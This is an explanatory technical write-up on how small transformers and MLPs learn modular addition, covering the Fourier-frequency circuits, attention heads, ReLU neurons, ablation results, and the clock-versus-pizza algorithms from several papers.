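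$$u\,\big(\cos^2(wa)+\cos^2(wb)-2\cos(wa)\cos(wb)\big) + v\,\big(\tfrac12\sin(2wa)+\tfrac12\sin(2wb)-\sin(w(a+b))\big)$$

The squares and the doubled-frequency waves each depend on only one number, so they are additive, leaving two cross terms. Along $v$, the head writes $-\sin(w(a+b))$, one of the two features from which a linear map can compute the logits.

The cross term along $u$ is less useful. The other feature, $\cos(w(a+b))$, needs both $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$, and the head supplies only the product of cosines. In terms of sums and differences,

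$$-2\cos(wa)\cos(wb) = -\cos(w(a+b)) - \cos(w(a-b))$$

so the wave in a + b comes with an equally large wave in a − b. Even if the model removed all the additive terms, a linear readout of this head could explain only half of the variance of $\cos(w(a+b))$. Something else has to complete the cosine.

### The same product as a direction

The product term can also be factorised, which makes its effect on the task easier to see:

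$$(C[a]-C[b])(V[a]-V[b]) = \big(1-\cos(w(a-b))\big)\Big[u\,\big(1-\cos(w(a+b))\big) - v\,\sin(w(a+b))\Big]$$

The bracket depends only on the sum, while the factor in front depends only on the difference and is never negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore give vectors that point the same way but differ in length.

This is exactly what linear maps cannot achieve. For P = 5, the summed embeddings of the pairs with answer 3 lay at opposite ends of a line through the centre of the circle. The product term moves them to the same side, with coordinates along $u$ and $v$ as follows:

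| Pairs | Direction of the summed embedding | C[a] − C[b] | Product term | Direction of the product term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) and (2,1) | 108° | ±1.118 | (1.250, 0.406) | 18° |
| (0,3) and (3,0) | 288° | ±1.809 | (3.273, 1.063) | 18° |
| (4,4) | 288° | 0 | (0, 0) | none |

Swapping a and b reverses the sign of $C[a]-C[b]$ and also that of $V[a]-V[b]$, so their product stays the same.

In principle, attention alone could nearly solve the task this way. Suppose a second head with constant attention cancels the linear part, and the model reads off the direction with one fixed vector for each answer. When the answer is 0, the product term is zero, so the model also needs a small constant in favour of 0. It would then be right on every pair except the 112 where a and b are the same non-zero number. This also works with the original sigmoid, because the direction depends only on which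 number gets more attention.

However, the directions for neighbouring answers would be only about 1.6 degrees (180/113) apart. The right answer would barely outscore its neighbours unless the weights were very large, which weight decay discourages. The trained model instead combines several frequencies and uses its neurons, and its heads do only part of the multiplication.

### Two heads that multiply and two that cancel

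A head can supply useful products at a frequency only if both its table $C$ and its OV output $V$ contain that frequency. According to Nanda and colleagues, heads 0 and 2 meet this condition. The OV output of head 0 consists almost entirely of waves of frequency 35, and that of head 2 of waves of frequency 52. Each head's attention pattern contains the same frequency as its OV output, so the head multiplies at that frequency.

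Heads 1 and 3 both attend with frequency 42, but their OV outputs contain all five key frequencies. Either head alone would produce mixed products such as $\cos(w_{42}a)\cos(w_{14}b)$, which are of little use for addition because they cannot be combined into a wave in $a + b$.

Together, the two heads avoid this. Their attention weights on the first number add up to almost exactly 1 on every input. If head 1 gives a the weight $A$ and b the weight $1-A$, head 3 gives a the weight $1-A$ and b the weight $A$. With the same OV output $V$ in both heads, the sum is

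$$A\,V[a] + (1-A)\,V[b] + (1-A)\,V[a] + A\,V[b] = V[a] + V[b]$$

The attention weight $A$ cancels, whatever function of the tokens it is. Each of the two heads is non-linear, but together they apply one fixed matrix to both tokens. The cancellation is imperfect and, with the rounded coefficients above, leaves a wave of size about 0.01, compared with 0.26 or 0.27 in each head.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that heads 1 and 3 amplify the key frequencies in the residual stream. They speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding matrix small, so the model uses two heads to enlarge the embeddings afterwards. This would explain why a linear map is useful at this point, but not why training produced it from two opposite attention patterns when a constant pattern would have given the same result.

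The cancellation also requires the two OV outputs to be equal. Nanda and colleagues state that the OV circuits are almost exactly the same, and support this by showing that the norms of their Fourier components nearly coincide. However, vectors with equal norms can differ. If head 3 wrote the negative of what head 1 writes, the norms would still agree, but the linear parts would cancel and the products would add up. Comparing the two combined matrices $W_O W_V W_E$ entry by entry would settle this.

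### The products left to ReLU

The MLP's activations contain waves in a + b at all five key frequencies. For each one, Nanda and colleagues took the two combinations of neurons that the output matrices read, and compared them with $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. The share of variance explained was as follows:

| Frequency k | Cosine of the sum | Sine of the sum | Head that multiplies at this frequency |
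|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 93.2% | 93.5% | none |
| 35 | 96.8% | 96.5% | head 0 |
| 41 | 97.0% | 97.0% | none |
| 42 | 96.4% | 96.4% | none, if heads 1 and 3 cancel |
| 52 | 97.4% | 98.2% | head 2 |

ReLU must therefore supply the products at 14, 41 and 42. This is an inference from the roles of the heads. Nanda and colleagues say only that the attention and MLP layers compute the products together.

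The inference is strongest for frequencies 14 and 41, because no head has either as the main wave in its attention pattern. For 42, it depends on the cancellation between heads 1 and 3. ReLU is probably needed at 35 and 52 as well, because each head produces its cosine of a + b only together with an equally large wave in a − b.

The table shows no evidence that help from a head makes the final waves more accurate. Frequency 41 has no such help, yet its waves fit slightly better than those of frequency 35. The neurons can create products from linear input alone.

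### Removing the heads or the skip connection

Nanda and colleagues also removed whole parts of the attention layer. The loss rose to 24.3 when they set the output of all the heads to zero, and to 19.1 when they removed the skip connection around the heads. Both are far above 4.73, the loss from guessing uniformly.

The loss of 24.3 is little evidence about multiplication. Only the heads carry information about a and b to the "=" position, so without them the model gives the same logits on every input and could at best match a uniform guess. The loss is much higher than a uniform guess would give, which shows that these constant logits strongly favour some answers over others.

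The skip connection carries only the vector $x_2$, which contains no information about the numbers, yet replacing this vector with zero gives a loss of 19.1. After multiplication by $W_{in}$, the vector adds a constant to each neuron's pre-activation, as a bias would. Removing it moves the point at which each ReLU switches on, and the high loss shows that the neurons depend on where these points lie. Replacing the vector with its average over all inputs would change nothing, because the vector is the same for every input.

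Neither ablation separates the linear part of the heads from the products. Separating them would require holding the attention weights at one half, which removes the term with $E$ and keeps $\tfrac12(V[a]+V[b])$. Replacing the sigmoid with a line does not separate them, since it changes the exact shape of the attention pattern but keeps the multiplication.

### Attention as a weak non-linearity

The fitted coefficients roughly indicate how strongly a head multiplies. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, the product term accounts for about a quarter of the variance of the output of head 0 or head 2. The cross terms, which no linear map could produce, account for about a fifth. The cross terms' share of the whole stream at that frequency should be lower still, because heads 1 and 3 add linear waves there.

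This weakness is partly due to attention itself, because the weights must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far they can be from one half. Even if a head always put all its attention on one of the two numbers, its product term would on average be no larger than its linear part.

Later work on similar models also found that attention contributes little to the multiplication. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, fitted waves to the pre-activations of neurons in transformers with one to four layers. In one-layer models, the great majority of neurons had pre-activations close to

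$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi')$$

with two constants $\phi$ and $\phi'$. This expression is additive, so it contains no products. In deeper transformers, waves in a + b appear in the inputs to later layers, after the first layer of neurons has already applied its ReLU.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues found that a few neurons in transformers with learned attention receive a wave in a + b as well as the additive waves, at the same frequency. They conclude that the model uses attention "like a weak non-linear layer". Attention is not strong enough to give every neuron of that frequency a wave in a + b.

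They also examined a published model with learned attention, grouping all neurons of a single frequency. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the pre-activations, and the input pairs formed the same filled disc as in a model that only adds the two embeddings. The arrangement of the points within the disc is better evidence against multiplication than the low dimension, which would not rule it out alone because a head can write its products along the same directions $u$ and $v$ as its linear part. If attention had fully computed the cosine and sine of the sum, all pairs would lie on a circle, with one point for each answer.

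Nanda and colleagues describe most neurons by formulas that contain products of two waves, but they fitted the activations after ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the pre-activations. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues present the two descriptions as being in contrast, but both can be correct, because ReLU can create products in a neuron's output even when its input is additive.

Disagreement remains about the two heads that multiply. If head 0 works as described, some neurons of frequency 35 should receive a noticeable wave in a + b. The later experiments do not test this directly, because they use other models. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' models add modulo 59 and train on 90 per cent of the pairs, with far weaker weight decay. Examining one frequency at a time could also miss a head that multiplies at another frequency. In the adding model, for example, looking only at frequency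 14 or 41 would show almost purely additive inputs.

The findings are therefore compatible if learned attention usually does a small part of the multiplication, at some frequencies, and ReLU does the remainder. On either account, the attention layer in these models is much closer to a linear map than one would expect from its softmax. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) goes further and calls learned attention unnecessary for tasks such as modular addition, citing a proof that a network can solve the task from an unweighted sum of its input tokens.

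## ReLU neurons and the output matrix in the modular-addition transformer

The attention heads of the modular-addition transformer pass a mostly additive signal to 512 ReLU neurons, yet the logits depend almost entirely on a + b. Nanda and colleagues worked backwards through this part of the model, starting with the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits.

### Ten directions in the neuron-logit map

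The skip connection around the MLP can be left out, since setting it to zero leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the tiny loss less than fourfold. Replacing it with its average over all inputs raises the loss slightly less, to $7.25 \cdot 10^{-7}$.

These increases in loss correspond to small changes in the logits. At a loss of $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$, the 112 wrong answers together receive a probability of about $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$, so the right answer's logit must lead by 15 to 20. Nearly quadrupling the loss reduces this lead by only about 1.3. The skip connection also matters little in most of the other models that Nanda and colleagues trained. The largest effect was in two-layer transformers, where averaging it out lowered accuracy from 99.6 to 98.7 per cent.

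This leaves the approximation $\text{logits} \approx W_L\,n$, where $n$ is the list of neuron activations. Each column of $W_L$ gives one neuron's effect on all 113 answers, so it is a function of the answer c and can be written as a sum of waves. Only the five key frequencies have a noticeable size:

$$W_L \approx \sum_{k \in \{14,35,41,42,52\}} \cos(w_k)\,u_k^\top + \sin(w_k)\,v_k^\top$$

Here $\cos(w_k)$ is the column of 113 values $\cos(w_k c)$, and $\sin(w_k)$ is defined similarly. The vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ have one entry per neuron, which gives the strength of that neuron's contribution to each wave. The formula's error has a norm below 0.55 per cent of the norm of $W_L$. $W_L$ could have rank 113 but is close to rank 10, so 5,120 numbers are nearly enough to reproduce its 57,856 entries.

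The formula concerns the weights alone. To find out what the neurons supply, Nanda and colleagues computed the dot products $u_k^\top n$ and $v_k^\top n$ for every pair of inputs and expanded the results in waves of a and b. For frequency 42, with $w = w_{42}$, the two largest components and the closest single wave are:

| Wave over the answers | What the neurons supply | Closest single wave | Variance explained |
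|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos(wc)$ | $64.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 68.5\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ | $66.6\cos(w(a+b))$ | 96.4% |
| $\sin(wc)$ | $67.8\sin(wa)\cos(wb) + 67.8\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$ | $67.8\sin(w(a+b))$ | 96.4% |

These are the addition formulas for the cosine and the sine. The two coefficients in the first row differ slightly, which is equivalent to adding a wave of size 1.95 in a − b. That wave accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variance, so most of the missing 3.6 per cent must come from smaller components that the table leaves out.

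$W_L$ multiplies the first row by $\cos(wc)$ and the second by $\sin(wc)$ and adds them, which gives a multiple of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. Nanda and colleagues therefore fitted all the logits with

$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This formula has five coefficients and explains 95 per cent of the variance in the 1,442,897 logits, one for each combination of a, b and answer. When it replaces the model's logits, the loss falls to $4.7 \cdot 10^{-8}$. Of the 12,769 waves in a and b, only 20 have a significant size in the logits. These are the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b, at each of the five frequencies. The additive components, which dominate the input to the neurons, are almost absent from the output.

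### Why the model adds several frequencies

Each wave $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ is highest when c is the right answer, so a single frequency would rank the right answer first, but some wrong answers would score almost as high. Let $x = a+b-c$ be an answer's error, and let $f_k(x) = \cos(w_k x)$. An answer with $x = 8$ scores $f_{14}(8) = 0.998$, because 14 × 8 is 112, one step short of a full circle of 113. At frequency 35 the same answer scores $f_{35}(8) = -0.990$, so adding the two waves brings its score down to almost zero, while the right answer scores 2.

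| Answer misses by | $f_{14}$ | $f_{35}$ | $f_{41}$ | $f_{42}$ | $f_{52}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

An answer that is off by 16 scores well at frequencies 14 and 35, and frequency 52 lowers its score the most. (Nanda and colleagues give $f_{52}(16)$ as −0.56, but the cosine is −0.65.) If all five waves have the same amplitude, this answer scores highest among the wrong answers, 2.41 below the right one.

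With a single frequency and a wave of size 1, the correct answer would lead the closest wrong answer by $1 - \cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.0015$. This holds for any frequency, since 113 is prime and some wrong answer is always one step from the wave's peak. To lead every wrong answer by 15, a model with one frequency would need a wave of size 9,700, while a model with the five key frequencies needs a size of only about 6.2 for each wave. Weight decay should therefore favour using five frequencies. The other training runs fit this argument. In a run that learned only three frequencies, the waves that $W_L$ reads from the neurons have coefficients between 81 and 327, compared with 42 to 68 in the main run.

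More frequencies would separate the answers further. If all 56 were used at equal size, the sum would be 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other answer, a lead of about 1.01 per wave. With five frequencies, the lead is already 0.48 per wave.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks that do use every frequency. These have no attention layer, only 512 ReLU neurons that receive the sum of two vectors, and they add modulo 23 after training on all pairs. For an idealised version with a squared activation function, the paper proves that the logits have their highest peak at the right answer and two more peaks, half as high, at a + a and b + b. These false peaks appear because the strength of each wave in a + b varies with a − b:

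$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c))$$

Adding frequencies sharpens all three peaks but cannot remove the false ones. The false peaks do no harm once the weights are large, because the softmax then gives nearly all the probability to the highest peak.

### Neurons grouped by frequency

$W_L$ combines hundreds of neurons, so its ten directions do not show what any one neuron does. Nanda and colleagues described single neurons by fitting each one's activation with a degree-2 polynomial at one key frequency. The polynomial is a weighted sum of a constant, the four waves $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$, and products of any two of these. It has at most 13 free coefficients, while a neuron takes 12,769 values, one for each input pair. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6 per cent), the best polynomial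 explains more than 85 per cent of the variance.

A good fit of this kind is weak evidence of multiplication, because the polynomial also contains additive terms. For an idealised neuron with the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(wa) + \cos(wb))$, additive functions account for about 77 per cent of the variance, and functions of a + b for only about 11 per cent. The second figure is close to the 12 per cent that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured in their ReLU network. If the adding model's neurons are similar, most of each neuron's output is useless for the answer. Yet waves in a + b make up more than 93 per cent of the sums that $W_L$ forms, so the unwanted parts must largely cancel between neurons.

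The outgoing weights show more clearly that the neurons specialise. Nanda and colleagues sorted the 433 neurons by the frequency that fits them best and placed 44 under frequency 14. The columns of $W_L$ for these 44 neurons contain waves of frequency 14 and almost nothing else. The columns for each of the other groups likewise contain only that group's frequency. A neuron's 113 outgoing weights thus reduce to two numbers, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Across all 433 neurons, 866 numbers replace 48,929 weights.

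This part of the model is therefore close to five separate circuits, each with its own neurons, whose outputs are first combined in the logits. The architecture does not require this division, since a neuron can read any mixture of frequencies from the residual stream and write any mixture to the logits. The other 79 neurons fit this pattern less well. The small remainder of $W_L$ suggests that they also write mainly at key frequencies, though a single neuron may write at several.

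The polynomials are fitted to activations that the model has already computed. Together with the analysis of the heads, they describe the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how ReLU turns one into the other. Nanda and colleagues show that the products are present but don't derive them from the incoming weights and the shape of ReLU.

### Replacing and removing parts of the computation

A formula can explain most of a component's variance and still miss the part that the answers depend on. Nanda and colleagues therefore put their formulas into the model and measured the loss on unseen pairs. The unchanged model has a loss of $2.41 \cdot 10^{-7}$ on these pairs, and a uniform guess would have a loss of 4.73.

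| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Fitted polynomials replace the activations of the 433 neurons | $2.48 \cdot 10^{-7}$ |
| Neurons keep only their waves in a + b at the key frequencies | $5.54 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
| Activations keep only the ten directions that $W_L$ reads | $1.19 \cdot 10^{-7}$ |
| Activations lose those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Logits keep only 40 components, all at the key frequencies | $7.24 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
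| The fitted sum of five cosines replaces the logits | $4.7 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did not raise it.

The first row is a mild test, because the 79 badly fitted neurons kept their true activations. The second is much stricter, because it discards the additive terms, which make up most of the idealised neuron above, and the waves in a − b. The loss falls by 77 per cent, so the model needs only the waves in a + b from its neurons.

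The contrast between the two rows about the ten directions is mostly expected, because $W_L$ has almost no content outside these directions. Removing everything else from the activations should barely change the logits, and removing the ten directions should remove almost all of $W_L$'s contribution to the logits. The rows do show that the activations are not so large in some other direction that the tiny remainder of $W_L$ matters.

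In four of the six rows, the loss is lower than in the intact model, so the discarded components must on balance have made the right answer less likely on unseen pairs. They may be remnants of the memorised solution that the model used early in training. The gains are modest in terms of logits. Even the largest, from $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \cdot 10^{-8}$, corresponds to an increase of about 1.6 in the right answer's lead. The lower loss also means that the formula and the model are not the same function. The five cosines omit the 5 per cent of the variance that makes the model slightly worse.

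Repeating the same ablations at intervals during training shows when the circuit forms. Between about steps 1,400 and 9,400, the model's loss on unseen pairs stays high, but the loss computed from the key frequencies alone starts to fall. Removing the key frequencies also increasingly harms performance on the training pairs. The circuit therefore develops well before accuracy suddenly improves, which happens when weight decay removes the memorised solution.

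### Other training runs

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more models that differ from the main one only in their random seed. Each uses three or four key frequencies:

| Run | Key frequencies | Loss | Loss without the key frequencies | Loss with only the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | $2.07 \cdot 10^{-7}$ | 6.5 | $5.7 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | $2.1 \cdot 10^{-7}$ | 11 | $6.2 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
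| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | $2.05 \cdot 10^{-7}$ | 6.7 | $5.5 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | $2.33 \cdot 10^{-7}$ | 6.8 | $6.0 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |

In all four, a single wave in a + b explains between 92.7 and 99.3 per cent of what $W_L$ reads in each direction.

The frequencies vary from run to run because none has an advantage. If we relabel every number n as 3n modulo 113, sums remain correct, since 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but a wave of frequency 3 in the old labels has frequency 1 in the new ones. The one-hot inputs don't encode the order of the numbers, so the model cannot distinguish the two labellings. The random starting weights and the random choice of training pairs must determine which frequencies it learns.

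Nanda and colleagues conclude that all their models that were trained with weight decay and learned to generalise use some version of this algorithm, though the fit varies. A model trained on 80 per cent of the pairs has two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and the sum of cosines explains only 63.9 per cent of the variance of its logits, although it solves the task with a loss of $5.83 \cdot 10^{-7}$. They also trained models with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. With a dropout rate of 0.2, these models used eight or nine frequencies, the cosines explained between 71 and 74 per cent of the variance, and the embedding matrix was not sparse in the Fourier basis. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these models had not trained for long enough, and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of what it computes.

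### How training leaves one frequency in each neuron

A neuron's weights start out random and therefore contain every frequency, and He et al. explain why only one remains after training. In their networks, the frequency-k part of a neuron's input weights is $\alpha\cos(w_k j + \phi)$, where j is the input number. The frequency-k part of its output weights is $\beta\cos(w_k j + \psi)$, where j is the answer. After training, $\psi$ is twice $\phi$ in every neuron, so the difference $D = 2\phi - \psi$ measures how far a frequency is from its final alignment.

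While all weights are still small, each frequency in each neuron develops independently of the rest. For a squared activation function and modulus p, the sizes change over time approximately as

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

and D moves towards zero. A frequency therefore grows fastest if it is already large and well aligned.

This growth magnifies small differences. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, with $\alpha = \sqrt2\,\beta$ in both, and one starts 10 per cent larger. The equations reduce to $d\alpha/dt = \sqrt2\,p\,\alpha^2$, so doubling the size of a wave quadruples its growth rate. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has grown only tenfold, so their ratio has risen from 1.1 to 11. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.1. He and colleagues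 call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights decide which frequency comes to dominate the neuron. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins.

The squared activation function makes the equations tractable. To justify using it, He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then replaced the ReLU with a square, which left the network's accuracy at 100 per cent.

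*Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that this analysis assumes waves are the right basis by decomposing the weights into waves from the start. The paper instead derives the basis from the training data. In correct examples whose first number is a, each second number b is paired with the answer a + b, so the answers are the second numbers shifted by a places. Each shift can be written as a matrix $S_a$, with $S_a S_b = S_{a+b}$. Because two shifts give the same result in either order, all the matrices share a set of eigenvectors. These are the complex Fourier waves, since shifting such a wave only multiplies it by a constant. For small weights, the largest useful term in the gradient is built from these matrices, which is why the frequencies develop separately.

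The objection is only partly fair, because any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves without assuming anything about the outcome of training. The new derivation is more useful for predicting the basis for other tasks. For bitwise exclusive-or on the numbers 0 to 63, the corresponding matrices have different common eigenvectors, the Hadamard functions, which take only two values, a number and its negative. In the paper's network trained on this task, the neurons that grew concentrated on single Hadamard functions, with the same function in their input and output weights.

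*Probability-Signature Dynamics* also attributes the selection partly to weight decay. Decay shrinks all weights while the frequencies compete, so a neuron survives only if its fastest frequency begins its rapid growth early enough. Stronger decay leaves less time for this. In a network with 2,000 neurons and modulus 113, the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had weights concentrated on one frequency.

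A direct test of the theory compared the simplified equations with real training from the same starting weights, using 50 neurons and modulus 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right frequency for 93 per cent of these. Only three frequencies were possible, so random guesses would be right about a third of the time. The result is well above chance, but it comes from about 25 neurons in a very small network.

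Both accounts describe networks without attention that start from small weights. Their derivations require a squared or smooth activation function, although both papers report similar behaviour in experiments with ReLU. A more important difference from the adding model is that every neuron in these networks has its own weight for each input number. Neurons can therefore learn frequencies independently, and the networks of He and colleagues retain all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. The adding model's neurons all read from the same stream of 128 numbers, and the model uses only 5 of 56 frequencies. The theories explain why each neuron has one frequency, but not why the whole transformer has so few.

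*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) bears on this second question. Manir and Rupa trained a one-layer transformer and two MLPs on addition modulo 97, then wrote each model's embedding matrix as a sum of waves. The five strongest frequencies hold 98.5 per cent of the matrix's squared size in the transformer, 74.7 per cent in the MLP with GELU and 75.6 per cent in the MLP with ReLU. An even spread would give about 10 per cent, so all three matrices are concentrated in a few frequencies, the transformer's far more than the others. Manir and Rupa suggest that self-attention promotes sparsity.

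That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which comes from one training run per model. The transformer and the MLPs also had different optimisers and very different amounts of weight decay, and either could affect how many frequencies survive. The transformer's top five include frequency 0, which is the same for every number and so cannot help tell numbers apart. This leaves four useful frequencies, within the range of three to five in Nanda and colleagues' models, which differ only in their random seed.

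## Modular addition when attention is held constant

If attention does only a small part of the multiplication, a transformer should be able to add modulo P even when attention is held constant. Zhong and colleagues tested this in June 2023 by training one-layer transformers with every attention weight fixed at 1. The queries and keys then have no effect, and everything before the ReLU reduces to multiplication by fixed matrices.

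Their models add modulo 59 and receive only the two tokens "a b", with the answer read off at the second one. The sizes match those of the adding model. With $x_a$ and $x_b$ for the two embedded tokens, the pre-activations are

$$z = W_{in}\,x_b + b_{in} + \Big(W_{in}\sum_j W_O^j W_V^j\Big)(x_a + x_b)$$

The first term comes from the skip connection around the heads and depends only on b. Zhong and colleagues leave it out of their simplified description, in which the neurons receive a linear function of the sum of the two embeddings. The earlier proof shows that a model with such inputs must get all its non-linearity from ReLU. The trained models still reach 100 per cent accuracy.

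### The pizza algorithm

The embeddings again lie on circles. At one frequency, with $w = 2\pi k/59$ and $E_a$ for the position of a on the circle, the midpoint between a and b is

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

As in the example with P = 5, all midpoints for one answer lie on a line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues call the procedure the pizza algorithm.

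The next step doubles the angle, which brings the two ends of each line together, and keeps the length. ReLU neurons can do this approximately, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The result is

$$\big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b))\\ \sin(w(a+b))\end{pmatrix}$$

Finally, the output matrix takes the dot product with $(\cos(wc), \sin(wc))$ for each answer c:

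$$\text{logit}_c = \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues contrast this with the clock algorithm, their name for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues described. In their account, attention adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, so the result for every pair lies on the circle itself and the logits are $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, without the first factor.

The extra factor does not depend on the details of the circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$ that stays the same when a and b are swapped equals $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ times some function of a + b. They therefore identify the pizza algorithm from a model's logits rather than from its circuit.

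They also read the circuit directly from the weights of a related network with two layers of ReLU neurons and no attention. Each neuron in the first layer was used for a single circle. The second ReLU was unnecessary, since removing it left accuracy at 100 per cent and lowered the loss from $6.20 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to $5.89 \cdot 10^{-7}$. Without it, the matrices on either side can be multiplied into one.

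### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

A pizza fails when a and b lie opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The pairs have different sums, 8 and 10, but nothing computed from the midpoint can distinguish them.

Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The main constant-attention model uses three circles, with k = 17, 3 and 44. At k = 17, the numbers 26 and 0 are 177 degrees apart, and the factor is only 0.027. The table applies the pizza formula to three pairs whose answer is 26, giving the three circles equal weight:

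| Pair | Factor, k = 17 | Factor, k = 3 | Factor, k = 44 | Logit of the right answer | Lead over the closest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 13) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.06 |
| (14, 12) | 0.237 | 0.949 | 0.027 | 1.21 | 0.14 |
| (26, 0) | 0.027 | 0.530 | 0.339 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

A clock with the same circles would have a lead of 1.06 on every pair. The pizza still ranks the right answer first for (26, 0), but only because the other two circles make up for the one that fails.

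Zhong and colleagues observed this by replacing the embedding matrix with an approximation that kept only one circle. The constant-attention model then answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The accuracy of a model with learned attention did not depend on a − b when only one circle was kept. With three circles, the learned-attention model reached 100 per cent accuracy, while the paper gives the constant-attention model's accuracy as 91.4 per cent in one place and 99.7 per cent in another.

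On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99.2 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention model's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75.5 per cent. The two formulas are strongly correlated, so the clock formula would explain about 80 per cent even if the logits followed the pizza formula exactly. The adding model's five cosines explain 95 per cent of the variance in its logits. By the same calculation, they could explain only about 81 per cent if those logits followed the pizza formula.

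The constant-attention model also contains a partial remedy for opposite pairs. Each main circle has a companion on which the angles are twice as large, so that opposite numbers coincide. The companion contributes

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)) = -\tfrac12\cos(w(2a-c)) - \tfrac12\cos(w(2b-c))$$

The right-hand side is additive, so it needs no neurons and cannot solve the task alone. It lowers the answers a + a and b + b, which are the false peaks that He and colleagues derived for their networks. For opposite pairs, this raises the right answer. By the end of training, removing the companions lowers accuracy only to 99.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions help early on and that weight decay later weakens them.

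### Telling the two algorithms apart

To classify many models automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. One of them, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. It measures how similarly the logit responds to the same change in either embedding. The responses match in the pizza algorithm because only the sum of the embeddings matters, whereas the clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

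Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the logit depends only on a − b, as in a pizza with one circle.

| Model | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Learned attention | 33.36% | 0.85 |

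Zhong and colleagues typically found ratios below 0.4 for pizzas and above 0.4 for clocks. In an exact clock, the right answer would have the same logit on every pair, and the ratio would be 0/0. A high ratio therefore reflects irregularities that remain in a trained model and is only indirect evidence of a clock.

They then varied the attention gradually. If $M$ is the learned attention pattern and $J$ a matrix of ones, the model uses

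$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

The number α is the attention rate. At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is fully learned. For a head that gives a the learned weight $A$ and b the weight $1-A$, with OV output $V$, this becomes

$$\big(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big)(V[a]+V[b]) + \alpha\,\big(A-\tfrac12\big)(V[a]-V[b])$$

The second term contains the products and is multiplied by the attention rate α. If $A$ and $V$ stay the same, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces the ratio of the second term to the first to a third of its original value.

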